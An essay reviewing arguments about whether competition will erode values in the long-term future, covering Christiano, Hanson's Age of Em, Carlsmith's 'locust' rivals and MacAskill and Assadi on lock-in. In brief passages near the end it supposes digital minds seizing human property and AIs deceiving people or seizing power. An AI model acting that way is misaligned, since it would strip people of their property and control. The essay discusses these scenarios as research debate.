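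History doesn't look like this, and Christiano offers two reasons. Animals and people mostly pursue short-term goals, so power tends to go to those who want it for its own sake. Parents and institutions also pass on their values imperfectly. Machines that planned far ahead and copied their goals exactly would have neither problem, so selection would favour patient agents whatever their goals. If two investors both earn 5 per cent a year, and one reinvests nine-tenths of the return while the other reinvests half, the first is about 48 times richer after 200 years, whether she is saving for a hospital or a private army.

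If patient investing pays so well, it is odd that no long-lived institution has bought up much of the world. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson notes that financial returns have long stayed well above economic growth, which suggests that few investors take a very long view. One explanation is that people may have evolved to discount the future by about half per generation, because a child carries only half of a parent's genes. Another is that people are bad at long-term plans, and very large projects usually run late and over budget. Hanson leans towards a third explanation, that cultures haven't yet found a reliable way to make long plans or protect savings from theft. Better technology might change that, but so far the evidence for Christiano's mechanism is thin.

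In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) accepts that far-sighted altruists could remain competitive but doubts that they would win. Companies, armies and rich egoists can plan ahead too. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care about the distant future, so selection for patience wouldn't remove egoists. Altruism might survive only as a minority value. Tomasik also expects values to keep changing for reasons that have little to do with selection, as they do now. Nobody would have chosen these changes, but they wouldn't make the future evolutionary in Assadi's sense, because competition wouldn't have caused them.

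The plan is most fragile at the start. In the comments under his post, Christiano concedes that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, which his argument doesn't address. He puts the chance that people will handle this well at between 50 and 90 per cent. One commenter replied that the first machines able to keep their values stable might be too inefficient to survive against machines that couldn't. If so, competition would shape which values survived before anyone had the means to wait it out.

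Assadi replies that the plan assumes a time when its followers are safe from their rivals. Without that, the altruists have to go on competing for ever, and their world ends up much like everyone else's. So Shulman and Christiano's plan doesn't avoid the three conditions, because it depends on a strong defensive advantage. It does make that condition easier to meet, since the safety can come late. If that cut the chance of no strong defence from 30 per cent to 10 per cent in the example, the lower bound would fall from 0.105 to 0.035.

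Moorhouse pointed out that even if settlers were safe from attack, they could still race for unclaimed territory. Assadi agreed that the most obsessive settlers might end up with most of the stars, even if nobody could use violence and whoever reached a star first kept it permanently. On Shulman's view, their obsession would gain them very little, because other settlers could claim territory nearly as fast while preserving their own goals.

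A slower group of settlers with a head start can stay ahead only if the difference in speed is tiny. Suppose two groups set out from stars ten light years apart, and one is slower by a fraction *s*. In the directions where the slower group starts ahead, its rival overtakes it after about 10/*s* light years. If it is slower by one part in a thousand, that happens after 10,000 light years, roughly a tenth of the way across the Milky Way. If it is slower by one part in a trillion, it would take 10 trillion light years, and the expansion of the universe makes anything that far away permanently unreachable. Storing a goal in a ship's computer should slow the ship very little, so Shulman's argument looks strong for settlers whose values concern only what they do after the race.

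### Rivals who only want to grow

Some values affect how a group is willing to race. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the "strategy-stealing assumption", Christiano's term for the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Altruists wouldn't want to do that everywhere, because that would leave them nothing to use. But if they travel 1 per cent slower than the locusts, they lose a head start of ten light years after 1,000 light years.

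Good values could be a handicap in more ordinary ways too. Altruists may refuse to lie or steal, or may need to protect fragile human beings. They may stop to consider whether a winning strategy causes too much suffering, while a less reflective rival goes ahead. They may also spend resources keeping their values stable, while others don't care what their successors want.

Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from a wasteful arms race, which better technology may help with because every side would be better off with a deal. Locusts have no reason to make such a deal, since they like burning resources. If they are a realistic prospect, strong multilateral coordination is less likely, and Assadi's lower bound goes up. Everyone else would have to prevent locusts from arising or keep them too weak to matter. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a lot of this, and he finds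 the necessary control frightening.

Assadi may be too pessimistic about bargaining. A locust that expected to win 40 per cent of the available territory in a war should prefer a guaranteed 45 per cent. It would consume its own share, but the rest would be safe while the agreement held. Such an agreement would face an especially severe form of the commitment problem that he takes from Fearon, because a locust would use its share to become stronger as fast as it could.

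Carlsmith admits that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he can invent whichever rival would cause the most trouble. Real competition might never produce a pure locust. When an audience member suggested half-locusts, he replied that selection could still push agents step by step towards valuing growth for itself. The size of the danger then depends on how much each step helps an agent compete, which nobody has measured.

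One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that space favours defenders. On that basis, leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's expected value by roughly 20 per cent. The commenter acknowledges the counterargument that the most efficient large structures may be too slow to dodge an attack. The estimate also depends on secure borders being enough, although locusts could still reach unclaimed stars first. Another commenter warns that a rush to launch probes would penalise people who wanted to think first.

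One commenter thinks there may be a 40 per cent chance that a civilisation could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything in its path. Ordinary defences would be useless, and a small group might be able to ruin the future for everyone. In Assadi's framework this would count as extinction, so the risk would lower the probability of an evolutionary future while making the overall outlook worse.

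A civilisation that solved all these problems at home would face them again if it met a civilisation from another planet. Assadi credits this point to the researcher Lukas Finnveden, and leaves such meetings out of the paper to limit its scope. Asked about this after his talk, Carlsmith accepted that a society which had restrained its own growth would probably lose to aliens that hadn't, or get caught in an arms race with them. He guesses that life is so rare that there may be nobody close enough to meet.

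## Would an unchosen future be a catastrophe, and what should be done about it?

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Civilisation survives in an evolutionary future, so such a future could be an existential catastrophe only in the second way. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for this possibility.

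*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) starts from the race to build advanced AI, where developers may cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. Competitors in other areas have the same reason to sacrifice anything that puts them at a disadvantage. Dafoe suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, competition could help countries, companies or AIs that lock in bad values to spread.

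Bostrom's definition compares the future with what it could have been, so even a pleasant world can be a catastrophe. Assadi argues that the best possible future could be many times better than a merely good one, because the number of future people and the quality of their lives could vary enormously. Competition has produced much of what is good in the present, but it would be strange if the practices that spread best were always the best ones. Suppose the present is worth 1, the best possible future is worth 1,000, and competition leads to a future worth 10. That future would be ten times as good as the present but would lose 99 per cent of the potential value.

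By that standard, though, a chosen future could easily be a catastrophe too. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, argues that even if humanity survives, it will probably achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have. The loss from competition is the difference in value between an evolutionary future and the future people would actually choose. If their choices would lead on average to a future worth 20, that loss is 10 in this example, rather than 990.

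It is also uncertain how much better the best futures are. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) are agnostic about whether the best use of resources is over a thousand times as valuable as the average of almost all other likely uses. Reports of intense experiences offer some support for the claim. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, sensations such as brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

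MacAskill and Assadi also discuss the view that value has a ceiling. They imagine a hundred billion free and happy people living in peace, and say that intuitively no better future would be worth a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction. If that world is close to the ceiling, an evolutionary future of similar quality would not be a catastrophe. But a ceiling has odd consequences. For example, the value of helping someone today would depend on how well distant aliens are doing. MacAskill and Assadi don't rely on the ceiling view.

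To get a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, we have to multiply the lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future by the chance that such a future would be catastrophic. If the bound on an evolutionary future is one in ten and that chance is one half, the probability of catastrophe is at least 5 per cent.

### The dispute over the Age of Em

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* has the most detailed description of a highly competitive future. An "em" is a digital mind made by scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. A company with a thousand vacancies could hire one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times, so wages would fall to roughly the cost of the hardware. Most of the trillions of ems would be copies of a small number of talented people who work very hard.

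Hanson is fairly cheerful about this. Ems need never be hungry, ill or dirty, they could have excellent entertainment, and most would descend from people who like working. The book's website says that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em", and Hanson advises readers who dislike the scenario to try seeing it as its residents would. But when the economist Bryan Caplan asked him on Econlib (2016) to rate the em world on a scale from hell to paradise, he replied that he was writing as an expert on facts, not values.

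In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objects that people value more than comfort and employment, which *Brave New World* has in plenty. He grants that a utilitarian would find it hard to argue against a world of people who are happy working eighteen hours a day, but he would still defend his own values, even if they are provincial and arbitrary.

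Alexander also doubts that competition would stop at happy workaholics. Employers could give ems the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, or take control of the parts of their minds that produce reward. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with software because each change raises profits. Eventually its shareholders are automated banks, its customers are automated companies, and the economy keeps growing with nobody left to benefit from it.

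In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that many apparently wasteful human traits are useful at work. Breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and friendship help people form alliances. Competition would therefore tend to adapt these traits rather than remove them. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the sort of person an em economy would copy.

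This is a reasonable argument about the early em era, but Hanson offers no assurances about what comes later. One commenter pointed out that an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing power could take over a whole industry, so researchers would have a strong incentive to keep looking for such savings. After ten such savings, an em would need only about 35 per cent of its original computing power. It might no longer have anything like a human inner life, depending on what the researchers had removed.

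Caplan expects ems to be docile from the start. On Econlib (2016), he argues that employers would copy the most robot-like people and could threaten the copies with pain. Hanson had argued that employers rarely use pain in advanced jobs today because it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists worked under threat of execution. He later wrote that a large majority of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

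In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that slavery has been rare in history and isn't especially productive today. He also notes that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or be killed against their will. But the history of slavery is only a partial guide, because slave owners could not search for the most obedient skilled worker in a million and then fill every job with copies.

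Caplan still hopes the Age of Em comes. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, he says that em lives would be "hard, if not hellish" if ems were conscious, but he doubts that simulations would be. Biological humans would own most of the wealth and become extremely rich. If he is wrong about consciousness, the same world could contain trillions of miserable slaves.

The answer also depends on what makes a life go well. Alexander describes an arrangement, based on Hanson's book, in which one em goes on holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, yet 1,000 of every 1,001 days these ems live are working days. A hedonist would judge the arrangement by how the work feels. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, copies that want to work may do very well, although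 their employer selected them for wanting to. On a theory that treats love, leisure and knowledge as valuable in themselves, the copies' lives go much worse, however cheerful they are.

Animal farming is evidence against the view that competition favours good lives, though people who hold that view can point to much of the modern world. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare digital minds bred for productivity to factory-farmed chickens. Chickens have been hugely successful at reproducing, but farms slaughter more than 70 billion a year, and breeders have made meat chickens grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s.

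Natural selection has also made it much easier to cause humans terrible pain than great joy. MacAskill and Assadi explain that a person can die within minutes, but nothing that quick can improve their reproductive prospects as much as death harms them. Ems with backup copies might lose only a day's memories in an accident, which would remove one reason for intense pain. Their employers might still keep the pain if fear made them work better.

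Even a terrible em era would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, because Hanson expects it to last only a year or two of ordinary time, although fast ems would experience millennia. In the book's chapter *Choices*, he leaves aside the era's influence on later ages, but that influence matters most for value erosion.

The fate of biological humans depends largely on whether they keep their property. Hanson hopes that ems would not rob them, because both groups would rely on the same legal and financial system and ems would want security in their own retirement. Assadi's case on AXRP for AI property rights relies partly on the same incentive, so Caplan's objection to Hanson would apply to it too. If each em generation has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations pass in a human year, the annual risk is about 40 per cent. That assumes a constant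 risk, but a norm that had survived for fifty generations might be harder to break. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that more freedom for AIs could speed up humanity's loss of influence, but also that AIs able to pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive people or seize power.

### Why prevention might fail or backfire

Assadi offers two reasons for caution about trying to stop value erosion. The first is that it may not be possible to do much about it. He defines tractability as the difference that an effort makes to the risk:

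Tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion | an effort being made)

The first probability assumes that nobody tries to reduce the risk, and the second assumes the best effort that could reasonably be achieved. Assadi worries that value erosion is most likely if competition matters much more than anyone's decisions, which is also when efforts to reduce the risk would achieve least.

Suppose history is equally likely to be easy or hard to steer. If it is easy to steer, the chance of value erosion is 4 per cent, and an effort to prevent it would halve that. If it is hard to steer, the chance is 36 per cent whatever anyone does. The overall risk is then 20 per cent, and the effort lowers it only to 19 per cent. Halving a much smaller risk, such as a 3 per cent risk of extinction, would achieve more, a reduction of 1.5 percentage points. Lowering the risk of value erosion by one point could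 still be well worth doing if it took few resources and the loss were permanent.

The second reason is that prevention could create other risks, particularly if it involves a world government. Assadi quotes Caplan, who argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* that a global dictatorship could be unusually stable. Its rulers and subjects would have no outside world to compare it with, and no rival would overtake it if its economy and science stagnated. Stagnation could even help the regime, because "avoid all change" is easier to follow than a rule that requires working out which changes are dangerous.

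MacAskill and Assadi give a way of weighing such dangers. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if it is avoided. With 0 for doing nothing and 1 for taking an action, the value of the action is:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first part is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in how good the future will be if none occurs. In their example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5 per cent worse. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, forming the government would gain 1 and lose 5, so it would be a mistake. Someone following Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, the rule of thumb of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would form it anyway.

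A larger risk can reverse that result. If the same government prevented a 10 per cent chance of a worthless evolutionary future, it would gain 10 and lose 5. But if it also had a 6 per cent chance of becoming a permanent, worthless tyranny, the net effect would be −0.7. Nobody knows these probabilities that precisely, so it is hard to justify creating a world government on these grounds.

In a footnote, Assadi writes that promoting multilateral coordination "may be more promising". He doesn't explain why. One possible reason, based on Caplan's argument, is that if countries stayed separate, people could still compare their own with others, and those under a bad government might have somewhere to go. This advantage could disappear if an agreement between countries became impossible to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI might enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if all its parties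 came to regret it.

### How AI could make values permanent

Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Written constitutions and scriptures slow this down, but texts can be lost and readers can interpret them differently. An AI could preserve much more detailed information about values, and it wouldn't have to die.

Digital error correction can make such records extremely reliable. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each bit, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong when the computer checks it. If the computer restores the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about three in a million. With five copies, it falls to about one in a hundred million.

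Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in a 2022 work on artificial general intelligence and lock-in, which MacAskill and Assadi summarise, that an AI assigned to enforce a constitution could maintain it indefinitely. It could store copies of itself in many places and check its current goals against the originals. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies of one loyal system, whereas today's dictators depend on officials and soldiers who may desert them.

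Value lock-in of this kind would prevent value erosion, and it would count as humanity choosing its future if people had decided what the AI should preserve. It would also preserve their mistakes. A government able to fix its values permanently in 1800 might well have included slavery. Even a perfectly copied constitution can leave open how it applies to situations its drafters never imagined, so a locked-in society might still need some room for judgment.

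Competition can also end in lock-in. It might reach a stable equilibrium once technology stops improving, or determine who owns space before ownership becomes permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think star systems may be easy to defend at the highest level of technology, partly because a defender could surround itself with dust that would damage fast-moving attackers. The first settlers could then keep their territory and values indefinitely, even if they got there first only because they were the least scrupulous.

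### What could be decided this century?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think many of these decisions could come soon, because AI systems doing research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and leave governments little time to respond. By their calculation, launching 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. A race for other stars may therefore be less remote than it sounds, although building and aiming the probes would be much harder than supplying the energy.

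They also expect rapid progress to create new competitive pressures. Countries that ignored safety, the environment or the welfare of digital minds could grow faster, and more careful countries might lower their standards to keep up. Better weapons could make blackmail more effective. This would favour callous groups, because a group that cares about many lives can't credibly threaten to destroy them.

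AI could also make agreements easier. Two governments could each give a secret to an AI negotiator that reveals only the final deal and forgets everything else. If each side trusted the negotiators, this might help a country negotiate when it can't safely reveal its secret weapons, but it would not stop either country from breaking the deal later.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought summarised as *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that reducing existential risk shouldn't be the overwhelming priority, even for people who care most about the distant future. The view they reject, Maxipok, makes most sense if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. They think this is unlikely, partly because groups with different values may divide up the future's resources. Giving a group with better values a slightly larger share would then improve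 the future without preventing any catastrophe.

They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and suggest both delaying it and improving what gets locked in. Governments could temporarily ban space settlement, require major treaties to be renewed, and prevent any one country or company from controlling the most advanced AI. These measures would give people more time to reflect on their values before anything became permanent.

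Some of these measures could make an evolutionary future more likely. A treaty that needs regular renewal protects people from a bad permanent decision, but it gives rivals less assurance that the others will still comply in fifty years. Dividing power among several countries makes tyranny less likely but leaves more competitors who have to cooperate. A ban on settling space would require strong coordination, since whoever broke it first could gain enormously.

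The article also presents a more hopeful view of steering history than Assadi's 2023 paper, which is not among its references. It counts irreversible value erosion as an existential catastrophe, but argues that evolutionary forces probably could not make a single kind of society inevitable, because future people will probably understand those forces and coordinate against them. The 2023 paper treats such coordination as an open question, and understanding a collective action problem is often not enough to solve it.

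The two positions are still compatible. Even if competition later makes it very hard to change course, several outcomes could be open now, and decisions made before the race begins could affect which one happens. The 2023 paper's doubts about tractability apply mainly to stopping value erosion once competitive pressures are strong. They apply less to rules on owning space or on the legal status of digital minds, if governments can settle these rules while there is still little to gain by breaking them.
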